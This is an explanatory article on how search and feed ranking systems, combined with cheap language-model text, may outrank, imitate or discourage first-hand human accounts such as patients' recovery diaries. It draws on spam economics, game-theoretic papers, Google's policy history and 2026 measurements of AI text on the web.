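# When Engagement-Ranking Systems Reward AI Text That Displaces Human Testimony

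## How ranking systems, spam and first-hand accounts are connected

Search engines, social media feeds and AI answer tools draw on far more text than anyone could read, so they use software called ranking systems to choose and order the few items each person sees. Some of the text people most want comes from people with first-hand experience, such as a buyer who has owned a washing machine for two years or a patient who has already had an operation. Language models, programs that write fluent text on request, can now produce pages that answer the same questions, or that pass for first-hand accounts, at almost no cost. People who study the web disagree about whether ranking and cheap text together push the real accounts out of sight, and much of the disagreement is about how ranking works.

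### How a ranking system works

Google's index covers hundreds of billions of pages, according to Google's guide to its ranking systems, and a search takes a fraction of a second. That is too little time to assess every page carefully, so large systems filter crudely first and then sort what remains more carefully. *E2E-GRec* (2025), a paper on recommender systems, lists the usual stages as candidate generation, ranking and re-ranking. *DRanker* (2026), which describes the Disney+ homepage, calls its retrieve-then-rank design "standard".

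Collecting candidates is the crude step. Its designers would rather let in some irrelevant items than lose a relevant one, as *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025) explains, because later stages can throw out junk but cannot recover what never reached them. A common method converts the user (or the query) and every item into lists of numbers, known as embeddings, and keeps the items whose numbers are similar enough. The model that does the picking is a retriever. In Google Search the first cut leaves "several hundred" documents, according to *How Google Search and ranking works, according to Google’s Pandu Nayak*, a trade-press report on the trial testimony of Google's vice president of search. (Researchers have also tested whether retrievers favour machine-written text over human text that says the same thing, a tendency they call source bias.)

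Next the system scores the candidates for relevance. The US government's antitrust case against Google revealed part of its method. One trial exhibit, the U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), lists three fundamental signals: the links that point to a page, the words on it, and clicks, meaning how long earlier searchers stayed on the page before returning to the results. Google combines these into a measure of how well the page fits the query. A separate quality score, Q*, represents trustworthiness. It changes little between queries and applies largely to the site rather than the individual page.

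Then comes engagement. LinkedIn's engineers give an unusually plain account of this step. Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking*, describe a model that takes each candidate post and predicts how likely this particular member is to linger on it past a set time, or to like, comment on or share it. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds the results and sorts the posts by the total. Ordering items by predicted behaviour like this is engagement ranking. X (2026), in the published description of its "For You" feed, gives the same rule as a formula:

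$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \times P(\text{action}_i)$$

X's version includes fifteen actions, such as liking, replying, clicking and following the author. Blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights. In a made-up example, a like has a weight of 1, a reply 5 and a report −50. A post with a 10% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a report then scores 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.15. If a slightly more moving story doubles the chance of a reply, the score rises to 0.25, whether or not the story is true.

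In the last step, past rankings affect later ones. LinkedIn's engineers turn the posts that members saw, and what the members did next, into training examples, and they update the model every day. A post that nobody saw supplies no examples. A post's popularity also affects its ranking directly. When Hertel and colleagues rebuilt the ranker, they dropped about 80% of its input features but had to keep those that record how popular a post already is, because the model could not infer this from a member's history.

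Google's engineers have met a version of the same problem. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), an early signal compared how often people clicked a link with how often Google had shown it. Because people click what is at the top, the first link for a query like "currency conversion" might get more clicks than the second even if it was no better, and those clicks would then keep it first. An engineer corrected the signal for position. A company can therefore weaken this feedback loop, but only if someone notices it.

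### Search, feeds and answer engines

A feed has no search query, so it uses the member's past behaviour instead and ranks posts almost entirely by predicted engagement. X's engineers say they have removed every hand-made rule about what makes a post relevant and now rely on a model of user behaviour, though filters for spam and blocked accounts remain.

Search engines rank results only partly by engagement. Google uses more than 100 raw signals, and Nayak said on the same call that the company avoids simply predicting clicks, because clicks are easy to manipulate and a poor guide to whether the user was well served. Google had a reason to say so, since it was resisting an order to share its click data with rivals. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), which decided the remedies in that case, repeats an earlier finding that user data directly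 improves search quality at every stage. Google's Navboost system is in effect a giant table of which results people clicked for which queries over the past 13 months. Both statements can be true, because clicks matter a good deal in search but Google also uses words, links and the reputation of the site. This gives Google more places to intervene than a pure engagement feed has.

An answer engine turns the user's question into search queries, sends them to a search engine, and passes the results to a language model, which composes a reply, often with links. An Apple executive quoted in the opinion describes a model that goes through the first ten links and gathers the information from all of them. The ranking that selects those links therefore determines what the answer can contain. That ranking may also be hastier than the one used for ordinary search. Google's Gemini models draw on a service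 named FastSearch, which retrieves fewer documents than ordinary Search and returns lower-quality results. A Microsoft witness told the court that answer engines treat search results as fact.

Readers who are given a list of links can also open a forum thread and form a view of who is talking, which is harder when a composed answer merges the posts into one voice. They may never encounter the people who wrote those posts.

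### What a first-hand account is

A first-hand account, or testimony, is a text whose value depends on its author having seen, used or lived through what it describes. For example, someone having a hernia repaired next month might search for what recovery is like. A surgeon's leaflet can give the usual number of weeks, but it lacks a patient's own description of recovering. *Patient narratives in an online hernia peer-support community*, an analysis of patients' posts, quotes one such description: "Today I walked to the mailbox pain-free!"

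People look for such lines because they often can't get them elsewhere. Kopecky, Speer and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Expectations in High‐Risk Abdominal Surgery for Cancer*, interviewed 34 adults shortly before or after operations much more serious than a hernia repair. Many had been told that there would be pain and how long they would be in hospital, but little else. "I was never really told what to expect," said one. Patients who wanted more turned to relatives, Google, Facebook and support groups for their disease. *The experiences and informational needs of women electing bariatric surgery*, a study of 208 members of an online forum, found that women also asked others about their medical, psychological and social experiences before and after weight-loss surgery.

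Under this definition, a first-hand account need not be accurate or typical. A patient can misremember, and one patient's quick recovery is weak evidence that the next will recover quickly. Someone who describes their own recovery and has a language model tidy the grammar has still written a first-hand account, though an AI-assisted one. AI text is text that a language model wrote wholly or mostly. The question of what a reader loses when accurate AI text replaces a first-hand account belongs to the philosophy of testimony.

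A ranking system gives a first-hand account and an AI-generated one the same score if its inputs are the same for both. Suppose two pages about the fourth day after a hernia repair are identical word for word, but a patient wrote one and a language model produced the other without drawing on any actual patient's fourth day. If the pages are on similar sites, have similar links and hold readers for the same time, they will score the same. The inputs don't include whether the author was there, and neither more data nor a better formula can extract that from words, links and clicks that do not differ.

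In practice, the inputs for spam and first-hand accounts often differ a little, and a ranking system can use that difference. An established patient forum probably has a better reputation than a week-old site with ten thousand pages. But reputation is evidence about the site rather than the account, and it can count against a real witness. A patient's careful diary on a new personal blog has few links and no click history, much like a spammer's pages.

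Google wants first-hand experience in its results. In December 2022, it added experience, such as having used a product or visited a place, to the qualities assessed by its human raters, contractors who judge samples of search results (Google, 2022). A page of first-hand life experience on a health or money topic can earn a high rating if it is trustworthy, safe and consistent with expert consensus, according to the guidelines as quoted by Search Engine Roundtable, a trade news site.

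Google says that quality raters' scores do not directly influence its rankings, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gains AI Overview & YMYL Definitions*. But the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google trained RankEmbed, one of its ranking models and the basis of FastSearch, on search logs and raters' scores. A preference among raters for first-hand experience could therefore affect the results indirectly.

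Any preference that raters passed on to a ranking system would be for pages that look as if they come from experience, because raters work mainly from what they can find on the page and around it. Under the guidelines, they should watch for claims of personal experience that "seem overstated", in the wording that TheGuideX's *Google Quality Rater Guidelines in 2026* quotes, but they can do little more than judge how a claim seems. Marketers have responded by advising sites to signal experience in their wording. iPullRank's *Google’s Search Quality Rater Guidelines and YMYL*, a search agency's advice to its readers, recommends first-person phrases such as "In our tests". That is proper advice for a firm that ran tests, but a firm that ran none can use the same phrase.

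### Content farms before language models

Filling search results with cheap text is an old business. Companies called content farms commissioned articles in bulk on whatever people were searching for, and earned money from the ads beside them. Kim recalled that the farms paid students 50 cents an article and produced thousands of articles on each topic. They exploited Google's ranking formula, which at the time judged a page's quality partly by how many other pages linked to it. Nayak described large websites of useless material that existed only to appear in results and show ads.

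Google responded by adding signals. Kim started a page-quality team around 2008. In 2011 Google announced Panda, a system meant to favour original, high-quality pages, and later made it part of its core ranking.

This was easier because the farms paid too little for convincing first-hand accounts. Fifty cents buys a few minutes of a student's time, which is enough to reword existing advice on hernia recovery but not to invent a convincing patient, with a job, a dog to walk and a bad night on day three. Inventing a thousand different patients would have taken a thousand separate efforts. Fake reviews existed, but they made sense mainly where one fake could bring in real money, as with a hotel or a gadget. For most questions about living through something, fluent and varied first-person writing cost more than the advertising would return. This is an inference from the prices, not a measured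 result, but it explains why experience was for so long a rough sign of a real author. Language models removed that cost. The notes of Kim's call record a remark that people still complain about quality and that AI makes it worse, though this is one engineer's comment, without figures.

### Three forms of displacement

Suppose there is a good forum thread in which a patient described each of the first thirty days. The person with the hernia could search and still end up without it in three ways.

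The thread may still exist but sit on the third page of results, below a dozen AI-written guides to recovery week by week. This is outranking, and it can happen even if the guides contain no errors. Outranking reduces the thread's exposure, which is its share of what readers are shown. Exposure can collapse even though the thread is still online. It can also stay largely intact as AI pages multiply, if the new pages rank too low for anyone to see them.

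When AI text imitates testimony, the searcher finds a diary of a recovery that nobody went through. It mentions the stitches, the impatience and the walk to the mailbox, and it takes the place of the real thread. The searcher believes the search has succeeded, so this form of displacement is hard to detect from clicks or reading time. Some patients were already wary. One whom Kopecky and colleagues interviewed said of a support group that "90 percent of the time" one must take everything with a grain of salt.

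Withdrawal happens when people who could give a first-hand account stop doing so, perhaps because no one reads or answers them any more. *Facial Reanimation Surgery*, a study of an online patient community, suggests how this might happen. In 86% of the requests for support that it classified, people were writing about their own operation. One patient, for example, described the swelling on day seven and complained of feeling impatient. Patients write such accounts in the course of asking other people for help. A patient who asks a chatbot instead may get a decent reply but leaves no post for the next patient to find, and better ranking cannot fix that.

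There are three main views on which of these losses is happening and why. One is that systems which reward matching words and clicks, and cannot check whether writers lived through what they describe, will give ranking places to whoever can fill them most cheaply. Another is that search engines, after years of fighting spam, already keep most poor AI text where few people see it, so the number of such pages is a weak measure of what readers get. The third is that AI text matters less than the loss of readers, because answer engines satisfy searchers without a visit and people stop writing for an audience that no longer comes.

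## The case that cheap text and ranking together drive out first-hand accounts

The first of these views is an argument from incentives. AI pages cost almost nothing to produce, so people who publish for money will keep adding them as long as each new one is profitable. Someone who has to live through an operation, or use a washing machine for two years, before writing about it can't produce pages as cheaply and will lose the places in the rankings that readers see. The argument doesn't require anyone at a search engine to prefer AI text, or the AI text to be better than what people write.

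### What a page has to earn

A publisher who lives off advertising can expect a page to make

$$\text{profit} = q \cdot v \cdot r - c$$

where $q$ is the chance that the page ranks well enough for people to find it, $v$ is the number of visits it gets if it does, $r$ is the revenue per visit and $c$ is the cost of making the page. The figures that follow are illustrative. If a page that ranks gets 2,000 visits at one cent each, it is worth $20. Suppose an AI page costs two cents. (A model priced at $15 per million tokens, the word fragments by which developers bill, would write about 1,000 words for that.) The publisher breaks even if one page in a thousand ranks. At the 50 cents that content farms once paid students, one in 40 would have to rank. A first-hand account that costs $100 in time and materials loses $80 even if it is certain to rank.

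| Page | Cost | Chance of ranking needed to break even | Profit per page if 1 in 100 ranks | Profit per page if 1 in 1,000 ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI page | $0.02 | 1 in 1,000 | $0.18 | $0 |
| Content-farm article | $0.50 | 1 in 40 | −$0.30 | −$0.48 |
| First-hand account | $100 | No chance is high enough | −$99.80 | −$99.98 |

The last two columns show the effect of a search engine making its filter ten times better. The AI publisher's profit falls from nine times the cost of each page to nothing, and less skilled publishers give up. But a publisher who can cut the cost of a page to a fifth of a cent again makes a profit of nine times that cost. The better filter does not improve the finances of the person with the $100 first-hand account.

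The first-hand account loses $80 even in a world with no AI text. People wrote such accounts before language models existed, so they must have had lower costs, better-paying readers or some reason other than money. The table shows why an advertising-funded publisher would choose AI pages, but not that those pages take anything away from people who were writing anyway.

For that, the pages have to compete for the same place. Suppose one place in the results is worth $20 and publishers keep adding AI pages until the next one would only break even. If every page has the same chance, they stop at 1,000 pages, or at 40 if each page costs 50 cents. Now put one patient's diary among them, and let $k$ be the number of times likelier the ranking system is to pick the diary than any single AI page. Publishers still stop at the point where a page's chance of winning, times $20, equals its cost. The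 diary's chance is $k$ times that of an AI page, so

$$\text{diary's chance} = \frac{k \cdot c}{v \cdot r} \quad \text{(up to a maximum of 1)}$$

With $k = 100$, the diary is certain to win against 50-cent articles, because no farm would compete. Against two-cent pages, it has a 10% chance of winning. A filter ten times better raises $k$ to 1,000 and makes the diary certain to win again, but a tenfold fall in the price of text cancels the improvement. The most persuasive part of the argument is that a ranking system that was easily good enough for the content farms can fail, without getting worse, against the same kind of page at a twenty-fifth of the price.

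Cheap AI pages also cover questions that the farms ignored. A question that brings only 50 visits is worth 50 cents to whoever ranks for it. A farm would have needed to be certain of ranking to break even, whereas an AI page needs only a 1-in-25 chance. Many questions about living through something draw about this much traffic.

The calculation favors the spammer in one respect, because it treats each page's chance of ranking as independent. Google's quality score applies largely to whole sites, so a thousand pages on one site tend to succeed or fail together. If a publisher spends $50 setting up each site and publishes 1,000 pages on it before the search engine demotes it, the cost including setup is seven cents a page, and about one page in 286 has to rank for the publisher to break even. Search engines use spam policies to try to raise that cost further.

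### What e-mail spam earned

E-mail spam works the same way, and researchers have estimated the sales from some of it. In spring 2008 a team of computer scientists infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, and altered some of its messages so that the links led to a harmless copy of the advertised pharmacy. Over 26 days they tracked nearly 350 million pharmacy messages. These brought 10,522 visits, or one for every 33,000 messages, and 28 visitors reached the purchase page. At the prices shown, those orders would have totaled about $2,732.

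That is less than $8 in revenue per million messages, when spammers reportedly charged a little under $80 to send a million. A merchant who hired them at that rate would have lost most of the fee. The team suspected that Storm's owners avoided the fee by running the pharmacy campaign themselves, and thought the profit margins might be thin enough for new defences to hurt the business.

Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, used research of this kind to estimate that spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million a year worldwide, while spam cost American firms and consumers alone almost $20 billion. Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Spam* (2012), a blog summary of the article, puts the volume at about 100 billion messages a day. Together these figures imply revenue of about $5.50 per million messages, close to Storm's, though the two estimates are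 not independent.

So a tiny success rate doesn't mean that spam will soon stop, and people who earn very little from it can do a great deal of damage. But filters kept e-mail usable by stopping most of those 100 billion messages before they reached even a junk folder. A spam message that gets through doesn't normally stop a friend's letter from arriving, but a spam page in search results takes a place that another page could have had, so search may need a better filter than e-mail does.

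### What creators do when engagement decides

Creators can compete by changing what they put into each item, as well as by producing more items. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models what they would do if a platform ranked by engagement. In the model, two or more creators each make one item. They decide how much effort to put into quality and how much into "gaming tricks" such as a sensational headline, which take less effort. Both raise engagement, but readers like the quality and dislike the tricks. The platform shows each reader the most engaging item that the reader would still prefer to nothing. The creator of that item gets a prize worth 1, and every creator's effort is subtracted from their payoff, whether or not they win.

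In the paper's main example the quantities are simple sums:

$$\text{engagement} = \text{quality} + \text{tricks}$$

$$\text{reader's benefit} = \text{quality} - \frac{\text{tricks}}{\text{tolerance}} + \text{baseline}$$

The baseline is the benefit a reader gets from an item made with no effort. Suppose the baseline and the reader's tolerance for tricks are both 1, and tricks take no effort to add. A creator whose item has a quality of 0.5 can add 1.5 units of tricks before the reader leaves, which raises its engagement from 0.5 to 2. A rival item of the same quality with fewer tricks ranks lower. In equilibrium, where no creator can do better by changing strategy alone, everyone adds tricks up to the limit and the reader's benefit falls to zero. If the platform picked items at random instead, creators would put no effort into quality and add no tricks, and the reader's benefit would be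 1.

Engagement ranking can therefore leave readers worse off than random ranking would. Immorlica and colleagues prove this for readers who all have the same tolerance and a positive baseline. When readers differ, engagement ranking can leave them either better or worse off. The platform may lose as well, because if readers vary enough, ranking by quality would produce more engagement than ranking by engagement.

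Two of the results fit the displacement argument badly. First, good items remain in this market, and quality and tricks rise together, because readers tolerate more tricks only if higher quality makes up for them. The paper looks for the same pattern in a survey of 1,730 Twitter users and finds that tweets whose authors seemed angrier had slightly more favourites (a correlation of 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed), though favourites are a doubtful measure of quality. Second, when readers all have the same tolerance, the average quality of what they consume falls as tricks become harder to produce, because creators still need the tricks and can put less effort into quality. If language models only made clickbait easier to produce, this model would predict higher average quality.

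But language models also make it easier to produce what the paper's model counts as quality. A convincing account of the fourth day after a hernia repair looks as if it took effort, even if no one had the operation. Immorlica and colleagues assume that readers judge every item correctly before they consume it, and acknowledge that this is a simplification. Real readers can't judge an invented diary that way, so they have no reason to reject it. The paper gives good reason to distrust engagement as a guide to what readers want, but weaker reason to expect first-hand accounts to disappear.

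### Competing with a model that learns from its rivals

A language model also depends on the people it competes with, because it learned from what they wrote. Yao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition*, built a model around this dependence. They start from the Tullock contest, a standard model in economics in which each contestant's share of the prize is their share of the total effort. If writer $i$ contributes $x_i$ and all the human writers together contribute $H$, that writer's share of readers is

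$$\frac{x_i}{H + \alpha H^{\beta}}$$

The term $\alpha H^{\beta}$ is the AI's strength. It grows with the amount people have written, but usually more slowly than that amount does.

If ten writers contribute 1 each, with $\alpha = 10$ and $\beta = 0.5$ (again, made-up numbers), the AI has a strength of 31.6 and the writers share 24% of the readers, or 2.4% each. If five of them quit, the AI's strength falls to 22.4 and the remaining five get 3.7% each. For a given number of readers, each departure therefore gives the remaining writers more reason to stay, which can stop further departures. This is little comfort to readers, because the total human share has dropped to 18%.

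Yao and colleagues prove that a contest of this kind has exactly one stable outcome if the AI's strength grows with human writing at least as fast as readership does. In a large market, the AI then reduces the total amount of human writing by at most a constant factor. They call this symbiosis, which is generous, because the guaranteed minimum of human writing shrinks as the AI gets better at using its data. With a strong enough AI, nine-tenths of human writing could disappear without contradicting the theorem.

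The outlook is worse when every creator can also use the AI for free. With several topics, the market may never reach a stable outcome. One writer switches to the AI, a rival responds by writing less, the AI gets worse for lack of new material, and the first writer goes back to writing while the rival switches to the AI. With a single topic, and under some conditions on the growth rates, a stable outcome exists in which the writers with the highest costs use the AI. If the number of creators grows much faster than readership, almost all creators use it. In simulations, the few who kept writing each did better than before, but the total amount of human writing fell. When the simulated writers could choose among five topics, they moved from popular to niche ones as the AI improved.

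Human writers survive in this model if writing takes them little time or money, if readership keeps pace with the number of creators, or if they know about something that the AI has had little chance to learn. A patient who describes an operation has had it anyway and needs only the time to write, whereas a reviewer may have to buy five washing machines to compare them. The model therefore suggests that patients' diaries would outlast independent product tests.

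I would be wrong, however, to treat niche topics as a safe refuge.

The AI that Yao and colleagues describe performs poorly on topics few people have written about, but a language model can invent a plausible diary of a rare operation by drawing on text about common ones. At two cents a page, this is worth trying even for a question that gets only 50 visits.

*How to Strategize Human Content Creation in the Era of GenAI?* (Esmaeili, Lim and colleagues, 2024) models all human writers as one team that competes with an AI over many rounds. Each time people write about a topic, the AI gets closer to their standard. If old material keeps its value, as with historical facts, people eventually gain nothing from writing and stop. People still have something to offer on topics such as news, where material dates quickly and the AI's knowledge goes stale. On this reasoning, a review of a phone released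 this month is less likely to be displaced than an account of a hernia repair, which will be nearly as useful in five years. The paper adds that an AI stays current for longer if it looks up recent articles before it writes. Answer engines do this, so recency may protect people less than the basic model implies.

### Newer models and a first look at a real market

More recent work mostly asks what a platform could do about the problem, and the answers depend a good deal on what each model counts as harm. In *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026), creators choose between writing about their own subject, at a cost, and having an AI write for free on whatever subject its output tends toward. Each item earns more when its subject has more readers per text. In one version of the formula, a subject with four readers per text pays twice as much per item as a subject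 with one. Most creators still choose the AI, so some subjects get too many texts and niche ones get too few. The platform can improve matters, and raise its own profit, by paying extra for high-value items, without having to detect AI text. But since nobody in this model can tell the two kinds of text apart, an invented hernia diary fills a gap as well as a real one, and the model doesn't measure the loss of first-hand accounts.

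*Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) adds the effort of searching through all the text. Past a certain threshold, making AI text cheaper lowers the total benefit to everyone, even though prices fall, because the readers who care most about quality may leave the market.

*Strategic Content Creation with GenAI* (Keinan and Ben-Porat, 2025) models a platform that pays creators a portion of its AI's revenue if they let the AI use their work. Creators and the AI can coexist in this model. A creator gains by agreeing if that portion is larger than the creator's own share of all the content competing for attention. If there are 100 equal writers and none has agreed yet, any portion over 1% is enough for one of them to gain. Each agreement strengthens the AI and shrinks everyone's share, which makes the next writer more likely to agree. Big contributors hold out longest because they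 have the most to lose from a stronger AI.

*Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that sells the work of two creators alongside the output of an AI trained on it. If the platform pays nothing for training data, it has to make sure the weaker creator still makes sales, or she will leave and take her data with her. Once it pays for the data, she has a reason to stay even without sales, so the platform raises the price of human work until nobody buys hers. She loses her sales even though the AI is no better or cheaper than before. She earns more, but consumers are worse off. If the same happened with testimony, people would keep supplying first-hand accounts, but readers would see only what the AI made of them.

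Evidence from real markets is thinner. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) examines self-published genre books on Amazon and finds that AI titles took revenue and top ranks from human authors through sheer numbers, not by competing on quality, as the lottery-ticket arithmetic predicts. But a genre novel's value doesn't depend on its author having witnessed the events it describes, so the study shows that volume can displace human work, but not that it displaces testimony.

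The theoretical papers can't fill that gap. In *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024) reviewed mathematical models of recommender systems and found that most are meant to anticipate or control effects on society, and few help to measure them. Models of readers have also developed largely separately from models of creators. Readers losing trust in patients' diaries and patients ceasing to write them would usually be studied in different models, although each change might well cause the other.

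### Writers who don't depend on the page paying

Nearly all of this argument assumes that a page has to make its money from strangers who arrive through a ranking system. Subscriptions are an exception. A reader who pays $5 a month brings in $60 a year, as much as 6,000 visits at one cent each, and two such readers more than cover the $100 account. Subscribers also come back without searching. But they first had to find the writer, so a flood of AI pages could leave established writers unaffected and still prevent new ones from finding readers.

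Reputation works in a similar way. A site that has tested appliances for ten years has links and a click history that a new page farm lacks. These raise its $k$, and some readers go to the site directly. But reputation builds up over many pages, and most witnesses write only one, such as a patient's diary of a hernia repair. The argument is therefore more worrying for diaries on personal blogs than for those on established forums.

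It is weakest for people who write without pay. Their side of the sum looks more like this:

$$\text{net benefit} = q \cdot v \cdot g + b - c$$

Here $g$ is the value the writer gets from each reader through replies, thanks or the sense of having helped, and $b$ is the value the writer gets from writing even if nobody reads it. Neither includes advertising revenue. AI publishers could drive what advertisers pay per visit to zero without affecting a patient who spends half an hour describing day seven because she wants to know whether the swelling is normal.

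She still needs someone to answer. If AI pages push the forum off the first page of results, fewer people who have had the operation will see her question, and $q \cdot v$ falls for her as it does for a business. How far it falls depends on how well the ranking system distinguishes her post from the pages around it.

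## The case that search engines already hold low-quality AI text back

Google says it has been telling useful pages from low-quality ones for years, and that its business depends on doing so. People who look up hernia repair and keep finding junk will eventually look somewhere else, so a search engine has to filter for quality to keep its users. It doesn't need a separate rule for AI text. Ten weeks after ChatGPT launched, Google (2023) told website owners that such text is "just content" and that using AI gives a page no special advantage in its ranking systems, which look for original, useful pages.

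Google compares AI text with the mass-produced articles that content farms published a decade earlier. It responded to worries about those articles by improving its ranking, and nobody thought it should ban human writers. It proposes to handle AI text the same way. Some automatic text is also useful, such as the weather forecasts and sports scores that software has long written.

The commercial incentive to filter has limits, though. The court in the antitrust case found that Google had unlawfully maintained a monopoly in search, and a company whose users have few alternatives can tolerate more junk than one with close rivals. Junk also drives users away only when they recognize it, so Google has no commercial reason to look for an invented recovery diary that satisfies its readers.

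### How Google's rules developed

Since 2022 Google has moved toward rewarding pages by people with experience and penalizing pages produced in bulk. In December 2022 it gave its human raters a standard for experience, which can affect search results when raters help test new software. In a typical test, according to Google's overview of the guidelines, a rater compares two sets of results side by side, one of them from the current system. A change that brings up more pages by people with experience should do better in such a test if the raters can recognize those pages.

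The February 2023 guidance allowed publishers to use AI, but not primarily to manipulate rankings. *It Works Until It Doesn't*, by the search consultant Ray, describes two large changes that followed. In September 2023 Google released the Helpful Content Update, aimed at pages that seemed made for search engines rather than people. In March 2024 it began its longest core update ever, a broad revision of the ranking system. By Google's own account, this update was designed to cut unhelpful, unoriginal content in results by 45%.

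Alongside the March 2024 update, Google introduced a spam policy against "scaled content abuse", which means generating many pages to manipulate rankings, whether a person or AI writes them. Under Google's current guidance on generative AI, a publisher who uses AI to make many pages "without adding value for users" may be breaking this policy.

On May 15, 2026, Google extended its existing spam policies to its two answer engines, AI Overviews and AI Mode. PPC Land, a marketing news site, noted that this came roughly two years after AI Overviews launched at scale. The same day, Google (2026) announced a guide to getting pages into those answers. Its main advice is to write "non-commodity" content. Google gives "7 Tips for First-Time Homebuyers" as an example of commodity content, because anyone could write it from common knowledge. Its non-commodity example is an account of why one buyer waived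 the inspection, with a look inside the sewer line. Google also recommends first-hand reviews over summaries of what others have written, and warns against making a separate page for each way of phrasing a question.

Google's official record, *August 2026 spam update* (2026), shows that the update ran from August 18 to 21 and applied to all languages, but names no target. It was the year's third spam update, after those in March and June, and Google announced no new policy with it, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Finishes Rolling Out The August 2026 Spam Update* (2026). Evidence of what it caught therefore comes from outside observers. Montti (2026), in *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content*, relays trade reports that it hit mass-generated AI pages.

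*Google's August 2026 Spam Update*, an analysis by the search consultancy GSQi, describes four sites that fell in Google's rankings. One, on a sensitive subject where Google demands extra reliability, had combined templated pages with blocks of AI text, and it lost its rankings for more than 200,000 queries. Another had copied product listings from Amazon and padded them with text that a detector scored as almost certainly AI. A third had over 1.5 million pages in Google's index, about 85% of them in its templated part, and also hosted some user contributions that looked genuine. The whole site fell, including the sections where those users had posted.

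GSQi describes spam updates as "patches" for spam that ranks well despite the core system. That supports Google's claim to be fighting junk, but it also means that the ordinary ranking had let these sites through, in one case for 200,000 queries. Another core update finished on November 24 after nearly two weeks (Southern, 2026, *Google Confirms November 2026 Core Update Is Complete*). *The Panda-Style Update Happened* (Taylor, 2026) likens that update to Google's 2011 action against content farms because templated folders and subdomains lost visibility.

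### How much of the web is AI text

To test Google's claim, researchers have to measure how much AI text exists and how much of it people see. There are several recent estimates of the amount that exists.

For *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (2026), Dolezal, Alam and colleagues drew 33 monthly samples of newly published websites, covering August 2022 to May 2025, from the Internet Archive, a library of saved web pages. They took the longest paragraph from the oldest saved copy of each address, dropped paragraphs that had fewer than 100 words or were not in English, and ran the rest through Pangram v3, a commercial detector that estimates from style whether a model wrote a text. The share of new sites classified as AI-generated or AI-assisted rose from about zero before ChatGPT to about 35% by mid-2025.

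That 35% includes texts that people wrote with a model's help, and it is based on a single paragraph from each page. Pangram also gave the team a research grant. The team says it applied for the grant only after testing four detectors and choosing Pangram's.

Dolezal and colleagues also tested whether AI text was making the web less accurate. They had 50 people check factual claims from the sampled sites and found no significant link between the share of AI text in a month and the share of false claims that month. This fits Google's position that how a text was made doesn't determine its quality. But the test was weak, because with 33 monthly data points a correlation had to reach about 0.34 to count as significant.

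For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, the Pew Research Center (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) took a broader sample of 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that takes a snapshot of the web about once a month. In the July 2026 snapshot, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI writing or editing. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35%.

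Both figures can be right, because most web pages are older than ChatGPT. If 35% of the pages published since its release are AI text and the detector wrongly flags about 1% of the older ones, an overall share of 10% means that roughly a quarter of all pages are from after the release. But only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date in their code, according to Pew Research Center's methodology. The 35% is therefore based on at most about 1,500 of the 10,000 pages in the July snapshot, and pages with dates may not be typical.

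Bestvater and colleagues also found that in early 2026 about 9% of .com pages showed signs of AI, compared with under 5% of .org pages and about 1% of .edu and .gov pages. This fits the incentive argument, since commercial sites have the most to gain from cheap pages.

The highest estimate comes from Graphite, a firm that companies hire to increase their traffic. Its *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* averages the results of three detectors on 55,400 pages from Common Crawl. AI wrote most of the text in 36% of new articles a year after ChatGPT's launch, 48% after two years and about 50% from early 2025 to early 2026. The sample contains only articles and lists with a publication date, the kinds of page a content farm would make. It may also undercount human writing because some paywalled sites block Common Crawl, as Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* notes.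 The Axios article also cites a 2022 Europol estimate that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026.

Graphite suspects that the share of AI articles stopped growing because publishers learned that they do badly in search. Under the incentive argument, the share would also level off, because publishers stop adding pages once the next one would only break even. But if price were the main limit, each fall in price would bring more AI pages, so a share that stays flat while models get cheaper would favor Graphite's explanation.

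### How much of it readers see

The largest study of rankings comes from Ahrefs, which sells tools to people who want to rank higher. *Google Doesn’t Punish AI Content; It Punishes Bad Content (331k Pages Studied)* (Law, 2026) started with a million pages from the top ten results for 100,000 searches in June 2026. About 150,000 of them were in Ahrefs' database and had at least the 350 words its detector needs.

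Pages that were at least 80% AI text held 8.4% of first places and 11.7% of tenth places. If AI text made no difference to the order within the top ten, these pages would have held about 10% of each. So among pages that reach the top ten, being mostly AI text lowers a page's rank only a little.

A bigger difference might arise earlier, when Google decides which pages to keep in its index, the collection it searches. Law took one page from each of a million domains, about 100,000 of which had enough text, and checked whether Google had indexed each page. Google had indexed 40% of the pages with the most AI text and 49% of those with little, so it had also left out more than half of the pages with little AI text.

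The clearest gap was in impressions, the number of times a page appears in search results. Among some 81,000 pages, those that were less than half AI text got two to three times as many impressions as the rest. Law doubts that Google penalizes AI as such, because performance declines gradually as the share of AI text rises, with no sharp cutoff. Law thinks it more likely that publishers who use more AI tend to produce worse pages. Sites that rely on AI may also be newer and have fewer links.

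Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* gives similar results for June 2025. Graphite collected articles from the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 search terms and classified 14% of them as mostly AI text, but only 7% of those ranked first. Since the detector wrongly flagged 4.2% of human articles in Graphite's own test, more than half of that 7% could be mistakes. Graphite also compared the ranks of one randomly chosen AI article and one randomly chosen human article for every search term that had both. The human articles tended to rank higher, by a margin too consistent to be chance.

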